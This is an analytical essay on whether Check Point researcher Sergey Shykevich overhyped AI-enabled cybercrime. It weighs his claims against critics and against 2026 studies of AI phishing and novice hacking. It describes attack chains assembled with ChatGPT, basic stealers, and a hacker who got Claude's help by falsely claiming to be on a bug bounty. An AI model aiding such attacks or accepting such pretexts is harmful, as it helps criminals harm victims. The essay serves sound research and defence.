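# Sergey Shykevich's claims about AI and cybercrime, and whether they were overhyped

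## What Shykevich claimed and the evidence he had

Sergey Shykevich manages the threat intelligence group at Check Point Research, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point. He spent ten years in military intelligence, mostly in cyber-related posts, and joined Check Point around 2021. Threat intelligence means finding out who attacks computer systems and how, which includes reading underground online forums where people trade and discuss criminal tools, stolen data and methods. Check Point sells security products, and according to Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), a review of the team's year, the researchers' findings help to improve them. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how seriously customers take a new threat.

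OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot could write emails, essays and computer code in answer to plain requests, and it had a million users within five days. Shykevich began warning about criminal use less than three weeks later. He said ChatGPT would help people with little technical skill. He also said it would speed up the writing of malware (malicious software) and phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up credentials, sending money or running malware. More sophisticated criminals, he said, would make better use of it in time. Other security specialists answered that his examples were trivial and the threat oversold.

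### The December 2022 demonstration

Shykevich's first statement accompanied an experiment by three of his colleagues. On 19 December 2022, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) described in *OpwnAI* how they had assembled a complete attack without writing any of the code. They used ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI model that turned English descriptions into programs. ChatGPT wrote an email that posed as a notice from a web hosting company, then revised it to get the recipient to open an attached Excel file. It also wrote the macro, a small program inside the Excel file, to fetch more code. Codex wrote a reverse shell, which connects out from the victim's computer and lets the attacker run commands on it. Codex also wrote a few extra tools, including a script to scan a machine for open network ports.

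The parts were crude. The first macro was naive, and it took several rounds of requests to get a usable one. The researchers stopped at a version they still called very basic, and they wrote that simple procedures could defend against the whole chain.

The people who ran the experiment were professionals. They knew which parts an attack needs and in what order, and they could tell a poor macro from a better one. In their request for the macro, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT is being used to create malicious emails and code* reprinted, they specified the programming language, the kind of file, what the code should download and when it should start. Writing that request takes a fair amount of knowledge about how such attacks work. The experiment showed that ChatGPT and Codex could produce the pieces, but it did not test whether a beginner could get them and put them together.

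Shykevich claimed more than the experiment showed. In a statement printed in Techeconomy's *ChatGPT Produces Malicious Emails and Code* (2022), he said that "anyone with minimal resources and zero knowledge in code" could now easily exploit ChatGPT. He added that such technologies were another step towards "increasingly sophisticated and effective cyber capabilities" and could affect the threat landscape for good as well as bad.

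### Three posts from underground forums

*OPWNAI*, a report Check Point Research published on 6 January 2023 without a named author, presents evidence from actual criminals. It covers three forum threads from the last days of December 2022.

In a 29 December thread called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware", a forum member said he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions. He shared an infostealer, malware that collects files or passwords and sends them to the attacker. The Python script searched a computer for 12 common file types, including Office documents, PDFs and images, copied what it found to a temporary folder, compressed the copies and uploaded them to a fixed server address. Check Point Research examined the code and confirmed it was a basic stealer.

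The script sent the stolen files unprotected, so third parties might have intercepted them. Check Point Research didn't mention any way to get the program onto a victim's machine or hide it from antivirus software. A Python script also needs a Python interpreter, which an infected computer may not have. Ben-Moshe and colleagues had raised this problem the month before and solved it by converting their scripts to ordinary Windows programs.

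The same member posted a short Java program that downloaded PuTTY, a common and legitimate tool for remote connections, and ran it covertly. An attacker could have replaced PuTTY with malware.

He was experienced and had earlier shared scripts that automate what an intruder does after breaking in, a C++ program for phishing credentials, and cracked copies of SpyNote, a program for spying on Android phones. Check Point Research judged him "tech-oriented" and thought he was posting to show less capable criminals what they could do with ChatGPT. His thread is evidence that a competent person could get simple malware out of the chatbot and was willing to teach others. Check Point Research did not report whether his less capable readers managed to do the same.

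The second program's author fits the warning about unskilled criminals better. On 21 December a member who went by USDoD posted a Python script for encrypting files and said it was the first script he had ever written. When another member said the code looked like OpenAI's, USDoD confirmed that the AI had given him a "nice [helping] hand" to finish it. Check Point Research called the script a hodgepodge. One part generated a key for signing files. Another encrypted files with the Blowfish and Twofish ciphers, using a password written into the script. The script also had matching decryption functions and functions that checked whether files had changed.

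Encryption of this sort has many legitimate uses, but it is also the core of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Check Point Research warned that someone could turn the script into ransomware "if the script and syntax problems are fixed". Code with syntax errors does not run properly until somebody repairs it, and that takes the skill USDoD said he lacked, though he might have asked ChatGPT again. The fixed password also made the script less suited to extortion, because Blowfish and Twofish use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a victim who recovered the script would have recovered the password too.

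USDoD was new to programming, so ChatGPT may have given him a new skill, but he was already an established criminal. Check Point Research described him as an active and reputable member of the underground community who sold access to hacked companies and stolen databases. One of those databases was allegedly the member database of InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies.

The remaining thread, posted on New Year's Eve, was titled "Abusing ChatGPT to create Dark Web Marketplaces scripts". A dark-web marketplace is a hidden site for selling stolen accounts, payment cards, malware or drugs, usually for cryptocurrency. The code the author published fetched the current prices of Monero, Bitcoin and Ethereum from an outside service. A marketplace's payment system needs these prices, but the marketplace also needs a way to take payments, accounts, listings and a way to settle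 disputes. Many lawful websites run the same kind of price lookup. Check Point Research did not assess this author's skill.

One of the three authors was a self-described beginner, one was technically able, and the skill of the third is unknown. Check Point Research nevertheless wrote that some of the cases "clearly showed" that many criminals who used OpenAI's tools had no development skills. Three threads are too few to support "many", and forum posts may not be good evidence of what criminals actually do. The report names no victim of any of the three programs. Elsewhere in the report, the team was more cautious and considered it too early to decide whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool of the dark web. Most of the other threads the team found in early 2023 were about selling AI-generated pictures on legitimate sites such as Etsy.

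Press coverage dropped some of the caution. Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code* presented the price lookup as part of an "entirely automated" marketplace that a criminal had made with ChatGPT, and left out the errors in USDoD's script. TechRadar's *Hackers are using ChatGPT to write malware* said that some of the authors seemed to be "complete newbies" to programming, although Check Point Research had identified only one.

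### What he said under his own name

Shykevich commented on the three cases in a Check Point press release, *Examples of ChatGPT being used to Develop Malicious Tools* (2023). His comment was milder than his December statement. He said ChatGPT could speed up hackers' work "by giving them a good starting point", much as it helps legitimate developers. He called the tools in the report "pretty basic" and said it was "only a matter of time" until more sophisticated criminals improved their use of AI. The unsigned report contains this prediction in nearly the same words, so it is his team's as well as his. The press release also suggests that someone with little or no development skill could become "a fully-fledged cybercriminal with technical capabilities", but it does not attribute this claim to him.

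Shykevich told Dark Reading that his immediate worry was low-skilled criminals, because a person now needed to know only what a piece of malware should do, and ChatGPT would write the code. He assumed that more sophisticated criminals would later use ChatGPT too, to work more efficiently or to fill gaps in their skills. *I, Chatbot*, from another security company, Recorded Future, similarly rated non-state actors with limited technical knowledge as a more serious short-term threat than states.

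His most concrete argument concerned phishing. Maria Korolov interviewed him for an article published in the trade magazine CSO on 16 January 2023, which Perin Investigations reposted as *How AI chatbot ChatGPT changes the phishing game* (2023). He was most worried by how quickly people in Eastern Europe were adopting ChatGPT, since their English was often weak. He said phishing gangs there typically hired English students from local universities to write their emails, which cost money and slowed them down. ChatGPT could write the emails immediately, and he thought they were much better than most of what the gangs were sending at the time. He expected a steep rise in phishing emails without the usual grammar and punctuation mistakes.

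He also thought criminals would feed stolen correspondence to a chatbot and ask it for a plausible next message, which they could use to break into real business conversations. He admitted that he had no cases of this, but said it was either already happening unseen or would happen soon.

Korolov's trials gave the phishing argument some support. ChatGPT refused when she asked it outright for phishing ideas, but readily wrote messages asking someone to review a document before a meeting, and a phishing email can look exactly like that. She also found Russian-language discussions from the first week of December 2022 about how to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia. These show interest in the tool but are weak evidence of crime, since ordinary Russians wanted to use ChatGPT too.

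By late 2023, Shykevich had watched criminals use these tools for about a year, and his account had become more nuanced. In an interview that autumn, Check Point's *What you need to know about AI (and it might surprise you)*, he said everyone was jumping on "the AI hype-train". He attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use and said the models behind it were not new.

In another, which Check Point published as 2024 approached, the interviewer asked him about the year's trends. He talked first about ransomware gangs that had started to attack Linux servers as well as Windows machines, infections spread through USB sticks, and attacks that knock websites offline. He said most of the AI-related threats his team saw were phishing, impersonation and deepfakes, and he called the sophistication of the phishing and deepfakes "unprecedented". His example was again that criminals could write perfect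 phishing emails in a language they did not know. He was much less impressed by AI's use in malware. His team saw criminals using AI to develop it, but nothing better than a good developer could produce. He said AI would take malware to a new level "in the near future", "but we're not there ..."

That judgement is consistent with his earlier warning about unskilled criminals. A beginner who can suddenly write malware as well as an ordinary programmer has gained a great deal, even if the malware is unremarkable. The judgement is harder to reconcile with his tone in December 2022, when he said that ChatGPT could "significantly alter the cyber threat landscape".

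A search of the web and news found no statement on AI under Shykevich's own name from 2024 to 2026. Lotem Finkelstein, a more senior colleague, spoke for the company on its 2025 AI security report, as quoted in BetaNews' *Cybercriminals lure LLMs to the dark side*, and on the annual report that Check Point (2026) released in January. The team's later investigations, such as Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) and *VoidLink* (2026), are relevant to whether the predictions came true, but it would be wrong to attribute their wording to him.

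### The three claims in testable form

Shykevich never stated his views as hypotheses, and some of his phrases are too loose to check. Taken literally, his claim about "anyone" with "zero knowledge" is false if a single determined beginner fails. A fairer reading gives three claims that evidence could support or undermine.

The low-skill claim is that AI mainly helps people who could not otherwise write attack tools or convincing lures. Testing it means measuring uplift, which is how much better or faster someone performs a task with AI than with the tools they already had. Existing tools matter because script kiddies, attackers who run other people's tools without understanding them, were around long before ChatGPT. MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) pointed out that thousands of ready-made malware samples were already a web search away. If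 the claim is right, beginners with AI should complete attack tasks that similar beginners with a search engine and downloaded tools cannot, and they should gain more than experts do. Shykevich's best reason for expecting this, which he gave Dark Reading, is that writing code used to be the obstacle, and a chatbot replaces it with the easier job of describing what the code should do. It is doubtful that this job is easier, since a person has to know what malware needs before describing it.

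The speed claim is that AI makes phishing and malware writing faster by giving attackers a good starting point. It applies to people of any skill, and the infostealer's developer is a better example of it than of the low-skill claim. A test would compare how long the same work takes with and without AI, including the time spent fixing bad output. Someone who cannot program may get a script like USDoD's in a minute and then need hours to correct it. The claim is strongest for phishing, where Shykevich could name an expense that AI removes, the hired students. For malware he had only the analogy with legitimate developers, and he gave no timings for either. Faster writing also doesn't guarantee more victims, because an attacker still has to deliver the message, get past filters and turn access into money.

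Shykevich's claim that AI-made malware would become more sophisticated than the basic early examples was weaker at first. In January 2023 he predicted that more sophisticated criminals would make better use of AI, which could be true even if AI only saved them effort and their malware stayed the same. In the late-2023 interview he predicted that the malware itself would reach a new level, and his remark about the "good code developer" gives a standard for judging that prediction. Confirming it would require malware that is clearly more advanced than the three forum programs, for instance because it evades detection or uses a zero-day exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. It would also require good evidence that AI wrote a substantial part of the malware, which investigators can seldom get from the finished program alone.

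He expected progress mainly because he thought the tools would mature while skilled criminals still had gaps to fill. In 2022 and 2023 he was mostly considering chatbots, which return code as text and leave the user to run it and find the mistakes. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, takes over much of that work. Results from the chatbot period can therefore show what was true then, but not whether his forecast was right. The forecast is also difficult to prove wrong because he put no date on the "near future".

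## Why critics called the threat overhyped

Marcus Hutchins made the most detailed case against the warnings. He spent about a decade developing malicious software, including programs that steal banking logins, but later changed sides and became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself. In a February 2023 article on his blog, MalwareTech, he argued that ChatGPT was essentially useless to anyone who lacked basic skills. He didn't name Shykevich or Check Point, but he was attacking the same idea, that a chatbot could turn beginners into malware authors.

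### The failed cookie stealer

Hutchins found that ChatGPT could write short pieces of code, such as a few lines of Python that load a web page. It handled each extra requirement poorly and failed to keep track of the parts when he tried to combine them. In CyberScoop's *Reality check*, he said that one working piece of code took him three hours to get. ChatGPT wrote a file-encryption routine for him, but it made elementary mistakes when he tried to add the other parts of a ransomware program.

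His example was a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies are small records that websites store on a computer. Some keep a user logged in, so a thief who copies them may be able to enter an account without the password. ChatGPT wrote a short C program that was supposed to open Chrome's cookie file, read the entries and display them.

The program had a placeholder where the victim's username should have been, so it would have looked in a folder that didn't exist. The right folder also depends on the version of Windows, the version of Chrome and the drive letter, and on Hutchins's own computer the file was somewhere else. Even if the program had found the file, it could not have read it, because it treated it as a plain series of records and Chrome keeps its cookies in a database. The program also had no code to decrypt the cookies, which Chrome has encrypted since version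 80, or to send them to the attacker.

A beginner would have run into these faults one at a time. After filling in the username, they might still have had the wrong folder, and after finding the right one, they would have had unreadable data and no idea why. Hutchins recognised the faults because he could read code and knew how Chrome stored its data and what a cookie stealer has to do. ChatGPT also wrote different code each time it was asked, which made it hard to fix one part and fit it to the others.

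He concluded that people were confusing programming with writing code. A programmer has to work out what a program should do, and how, before writing it. He compared AI to a high-level programming language, which spares programmers from writing instructions close to what the processor runs but doesn't replace the programmers. The comparison partly supports the other side, since high-level languages allowed many more people to program.

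Like Check Point's December demonstration, though, his experiment didn't involve a beginner.

Shykevich conceded part of the critics' argument, telling CyberScoop that an attacker "has to know what exactly he wants" and that simply asking for malware "won't produce anything really useful". This contradicts his December remark about people with "zero knowledge in code".

### What criminals already had

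Hutchins thought even a working cookie stealer would have made little difference. A beginner could find ready-made malware online or pay a developer who advertised on hacking forums. ChatGPT also refused many malicious requests. Hutchins usually found the same example on Google faster than he could get the chatbot to write it, and he ridiculed the idea of a criminal who understood malware design but couldn't search the web.

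Hutchins made the same point about polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code so that no two copies look alike. The security company CyberArk had said that ChatGPT could produce polymorphic malware capable of getting past security products. Hutchins answered that polymorphism was an old trick against antivirus programs that recognised malware by its code. Modern products also monitor a program's behaviour, which stays the same when the code is rewritten. Criminals who wanted to disguise their malware could already pay for "crypting services", which he considered far better than anything ChatGPT offered.

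Hutchins saw no reason for a criminal to have ChatGPT compose a phishing email in a language the criminal couldn't read. The criminal could write exactly what he wanted in his own language, then use Google Translate or hire a cheap human translator on a site such as Fiverr. Phishers didn't need help with the design either, since they could copy the HTML code of a genuine company email and change the text. When Hutchins asked ChatGPT for a phishing email, he got a stock warning about a compromised account.

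This argument works well against the claim that ChatGPT made foreign-language phishing possible, but less well against Shykevich's complaint that it removed the cost and delay of hiring English students. Hutchins himself wrote that translation software was poor at tone and formality, and that criminals had therefore paid human translators for decades, an expense ChatGPT threatened to remove. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia University computer scientist who advised the security company Barracuda, told CyberScoop that ChatGPT "reduces the investment required".

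Hutchins accepted a similar argument for other kinds of crime. Troll farms and tech-support scams employ hundreds of people to talk to their targets, and he thought language models might take over some of this work if they stayed cheaper than workers in developing countries. But cheaper messages may not produce many more victims. Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said phishing was "already so successful that it might not make a huge difference".

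### Forum posts and vendors' publicity

People who disagreed with Hutchins often sent him links to hacking forums where criminals were discussing ChatGPT. He called this circular reporting, because security companies had spent months advertising ChatGPT as a hacking tool and that had led criminals to talk about it. He compared it to announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, then citing posts by people looking for the money as evidence that it existed. The posts he had seen came from people selling access to ChatGPT, competent programmers who wanted attention, and beginners asking why their code didn't work.

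The objection works well against counts of posts. On the dark web and closed forums, Recorded Future found more than 1,500 references to using ChatGPT for malware and demonstration code. That number measures how much people were talking, and perhaps experimenting, but not how many attacks they carried out. The objection is less convincing against Check Point's three threads, which included code and appeared within about a month of ChatGPT's release, before most of the publicity. Still, none of the three showed a beginner with working malware.

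Hutchins accused security companies' marketing teams of "inventing problems for the AI to solve". They had an obvious motive, because a customer who believes AI has transformed attacks may buy a new defence. That doesn't make the companies' claims false, though, and Check Point described the forum programs in enough detail for readers to see how basic they were.

A later case strengthened the accusation. In autumn 2025 Hutchins disputed an MIT study that had found 80% of ransomware attacks to be AI-related, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026). Among other things, the study described WannaCry as AI-powered, although that attack happened five years before ChatGPT's release. Hutchins said executives selling AI security products had seized on the paper, which circulated for months before he and a few others examined it. After the criticism, MIT's business school removed references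 to the paper from a public article. Magonia reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont coined "cyberslop" for baseless claims about AI threats from trusted institutions that profit from their reputation for expertise.

### Official and industry support

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with much of Hutchins's case about malware. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March 2023, two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J, wrote that chatbots could save experts time on simple tasks, because an expert can check the output. For complex malware, they thought an expert would find it easier to start from scratch than to correct the chatbot's output. They saw only a low risk that a less skilled attacker would use a chatbot to write highly capable malware.

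They were closer to Shykevich on phishing, and expected more convincing emails from attackers who had technical ability but weak language skills. They also described a use that Hutchins's article had not considered. An intruder who gets stuck inside a network could ask a chatbot what to do next and get an answer better suited to his situation than a search engine's results. The advice might help him get further, or it might be wrong and get him caught sooner.

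In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*, published later that month, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security agreed with the NCSC. He said ChatGPT couldn't test whether its code worked and sounded equally confident either way. This explains why the cookie stealer could look finished and still be useless. Coding agents can test their code.

Jeffrey Wells, a partner at the firm Sigma7, told Dark Reading that the threats were "massively overhyped". Like Hutchins, he saw little reason for criminals to write malware with ChatGPT when they could use existing malware or buy criminal services. He also thought the exaggeration was harmful because it diverted scarce staff and money from more immediate threats. He said companies should concentrate on security fundamentals and risk management. He is probably right that attention is limited, but the article has no figures on how much any company diverted.

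### Replies and remaining disagreements

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, commented on Check Point's report a month before Hutchins published his article. In Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), he wrote that he didn't know "how much of a thing this will end up being". He said the code wasn't that good, but he called it a start and expected the technology to improve. He thought the important thing was that it gave script kiddies new capabilities, though he offered no evidence for this beyond the report. One reader, Stéphane Bortzmeyer, dismissed the report as an attempt at publicity.

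Patrick Harr answered the critics more directly. He told Dark Reading that calling ChatGPT low risk was "like putting your head in the sand", and that ChatGPT was only the beginning of generative AI. He wanted the industry to develop AI defences against AI threats. As chief executive of the security vendor SlashNext, Harr had the kind of commercial interest Hutchins was complaining about.

Nobody in this exchange, Shykevich included, thought the early examples were impressive. They disagreed about whether a chatbot added anything to the tools criminals already had. Hutchins treated ChatGPT as a poor substitute for those tools, while Lohn worried that it would help people use them. He told CyberScoop that ChatGPT could guide people through an intrusion using free, existing tools, without any new malware. If he was right, the abundance of ready-made malware makes a chatbot more useful to a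 beginner, and Hutchins's best argument is much weaker.

They also disagreed about the future. Hutchins accepted that the models would improve, but predicted that their filters would too, putting malicious use far beyond the reach of unskilled people. The NCSC's directors wrote that the balance between writing malware by hand and correcting a model's version "will change as LLMs improve", and made no such prediction about filters.

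The filtering forecast has not held up well. It assumed that criminals would depend on models run by companies, and that those companies would recognise and refuse malicious requests. Aaron Walton, a colleague of Hutchins, said in April 2026 that someone who hacked Mexican government bodies had got help from Anthropic's model Claude by claiming to be on a bug bounty, an authorised search for security flaws. Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that filters would fail in the long run because people could share open models and run them on their own computers.

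Hutchins partly answered the argument about open models by criticising WormGPT, a much-publicised criminal chatbot that was an open model with instructions to help hackers. He compared using it to painting a house with a toothbrush. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out better open models.

### Later positions

The NCSC became more worried as the models improved. In January 2024 it said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Its May 2025 assessment, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, still described attackers as using AI to support existing tactics. By June 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were warning in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that the most advanced models would transform attack and defence within months. They also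 said AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", which is close to Shykevich's claim about low-skilled attackers.

Schneier lost most of his early uncertainty. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote that AI could turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals "an outsized advantage". In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), on the same site, he still allowed for commercial motives, suggesting that Anthropic's warnings about its model Mythos helped its valuation, but he considered the danger real.

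A search found no later view from Hamiel. Hutchins has changed his mind very little. By April 2026 he was working for Expel, itself a security vendor. In an interview in *AI malware* (Finch, 2026), he described new tests in which he tried to get malware from AI models, both as an expert and while pretending to be a novice. As a novice, he usually got malware that didn't work. Requests typical of someone with moderate skill produced common techniques that antivirus programs were likely to catch. As an expert, he worked a little faster with the models. He rated the threat of AI malware at three out of ten, and perhaps five for models released over the following two years. Walton gave it a six.

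Hutchins is an expert who pretended to be a novice, which is a poor substitute for testing a real novice, and he didn't say which models he used. His employer's summary of the interview (Scholes, 2026) seems closer to Shykevich's view than Hutchins's own remarks do. It describes the real change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more attackers can do more things cheaply.

In September 2026 Hutchins relied more on what criminals were choosing to do. He wrote in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that most of them had not adopted generative AI, "at least not yet", because criminal services were cheaper and worked better. He also denied that AI explained why intruders were moving through networks faster. According to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a higher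 level of access, but that time had been falling since before ChatGPT. Hutchins promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began.

*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, agreed with Hutchins's advice on defence but objected that outsiders could not check what he had seen of criminals' operations. Hutchins had made the same complaint about vendors. He had also accepted CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure while rejecting its finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased by 89%. And he had left out an amateur in Addis Ababa who, according to published session logs, used AI coding tools to break into at least 14 companies.

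## Whether AI helps criminals with little skill

Shykevich and his critics argued mostly from experience and a few examples. By 2026, researchers had run controlled experiments on phishing and on breaking into computers, and others had read thousands of forum threads to learn how criminals were using AI.

### Phishing experiments

In the largest experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). More than half got a generic message, either a password notice written by a human or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

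The others got spear phishing, meaning emails tailored to each recipient. For 100 of them, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target online and two minutes writing the email. For another 3,310, a fully automated program searched the web for the target's email address, had a language model turn the first five results into a profile, picked a suitable invented sender and wrote the email. The researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware.

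Among people who got a generic email, 4.1% clicked the link in the human's version and 3.7% in the AI's. So AI had no measurable advantage in ordinary mass phishing, as Hutchins would have expected. Among people who got a personalised email, 24.2% clicked the link in the human's version and 10.0% in the AI's.

Czybik and colleagues calculated that personalisation by AI raised the click rate to 2.7 times that of the AI's generic email. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the study, gives 2.4 times the rate of the human's generic email. Both figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the program could only personalise emails to people it could find online, while most of the generic emails went to people it could not find. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have an online presence, and these people clicked more often,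 at an average rate of about 6%. Personalisation by AI raised the click rate to about 1.7 times theirs.

A phisher might do better outside the experiment, because the university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise and a criminal could use stronger models. However, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. That may not have made much difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

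The AI's main advantage was that it was faster and cheaper. Each personalised email took it about 45 seconds of computing and cost about three cents, while the human needed seven minutes. The human spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. In the same time the AI could have written about 930 emails, which at its usual click rate would have got about 93 clicks with no human work.

This partly answers the objection that phishing was already easy. That was true of generic phishing, which AI did not improve. Personalised phishing worked much better, but it took too long to use on thousands of people until AI made it faster.

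AI did better in a smaller experiment. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), including Schneier, recruited 101 people at universities who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". 12% clicked the link in an adapted spam message, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a human had checked and sometimes corrected.

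The tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks. These experts wrote one message about a research project for everybody in their group, whereas the expert in Braunschweig studied each target. A formatting mistake also changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked. With about 25 people in each group, a single click changed a group's click rate by four percentage points.

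The time savings are more convincing. Researching and writing a personalised email by hand took about 34 minutes, while checking the AI's work took a person 2 minutes 41 seconds. Full automation cost about four cents per email. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but nobody had good figures for how many clicks earn a criminal money, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

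Both experiments support the speed claim for phishing, but neither tested the people Shykevich was worried about. The human emails came from experts, not from scammers with weak English, who would presumably gain more from AI because they would do worse without it. The researchers also had the skill to build their tools, while a beginner would have to wait for someone to sell a finished one. Heiding and colleagues spent about 260 hours building their tool, time they valued at $16,120. They estimated that a criminal who built one would have to target between 2,832 and 45,860 people to break even.

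Criminals seem to have been slow to adopt AI for phishing. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026), the security company Hoxhunt classed less than 5% of the phishing it saw as AI-generated for most of 2025, before a 14-fold increase late in the year. The steep rise that Shykevich predicted in January 2023 may have taken almost three years to arrive, although Hoxhunt can only count the emails it recognises as AI-written.

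### Novices with chatbots

The claim that AI helps low-skilled criminals also covers hacking. The research institute RAND tested this in a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave a set of hacking challenges to 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time as chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

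The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. This fits the low-skill claim, but the differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

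The chatbots may still have helped, because dividing 157 people by access to AI and again by skill left groups small enough to hide a moderate effect. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift and thought that AI had given novices some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The models also refused some requests from half of their users, which slowed the work down.

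A smaller experiment found clearer evidence of uplift. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, compared novices who had code from mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, and got an average of 0.88 steps further with the AI's code (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers combined the results task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it. The interval for that estimate ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that would mean the code had no effect.

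Weaker participants gained the most and closed almost half of the gap to the best ones. This is the best experimental support for the claim that AI helps criminals with little skill, although some of the gain may be luck, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. The researchers also divided each task into steps beforehand, and Hutchins considered that kind of planning the hard part of programming. The experiment compared AI with the internet, so it could not show whether AI beats the criminal services that beginners can buy.

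Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in one contest. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported large gains for experienced teams using AI and worse results for less skilled ones. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

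### The same challenges with a coding agent

RAND's trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used plain instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

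The two results are compatible because the person had a different job in each. A trial participant had to decide what to ask, follow the chatbot's advice, notice when it had failed and describe the failure well enough to get a better answer. A novice could go wrong at any of these steps even if the advice was good. Claude Code ran the commands and dealt with the errors itself, which left little for the novice to get wrong. With Hutchins's broken cookie stealer, for example, an agent would have run the program, found that the folder didn't exist and looked for the right one.

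Sperisen and colleagues also used newer models in the retest, so it is impossible to tell how much the models and the new way of using them each contributed.

The retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it did not directly measure how much AI helps people with little skill. The researchers inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible because their instructions were so simple, but a beginner might still give up during installation or fail to notice a stuck process. In one case, a model also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, so not every solution was independent.

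The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports the inference. Its researchers tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two practice networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models got further when they were allowed to generate more text, which requires money from an operator but no particular technical skill. Generating ten times as much text improved their progress by up to 59%.

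Neither RAND study measured crime. A practice challenge is designed to have a solution, and nobody is watching the system or trying to throw the intruder out. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders for this reason, and noted that AI may be helping defenders too. A criminal also has to find a worthwhile victim and avoid arrest. The trial's participants volunteered for the challenges, whereas a criminal can choose an easier way to make money.

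### What forum members did with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied underground forums to find out what criminals were choosing. They searched more than 100 million posts for terms related to AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used a computer model to sort these by topic, then analysed about 3,200 threads closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. This is a much better basis for claims about criminals in general than Check Point's three threads.

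They found that AI mostly helped people who could already program. Skilled members used chatbots instead of searching for error messages or copying code from websites, and many of their success stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little help from the tools. One member warned that people who didn't understand code wouldn't know which part had broken, and would struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. For attacks, beginners still found ready-made scripts more useful, as Hutchins had argued.

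Shykevich thought that writing code had been the obstacle for beginners, but Hughes and colleagues argued that technical skill matters only marginally in most modern cybercrime. Criminals can get ready-made software, and success depends more on dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out. If that is right, a chatbot that writes code removes an obstacle that most criminals had already found a way around. AI also did not replace the forums as a place to learn, because newcomers wanted company and a sense of belonging as well as information.

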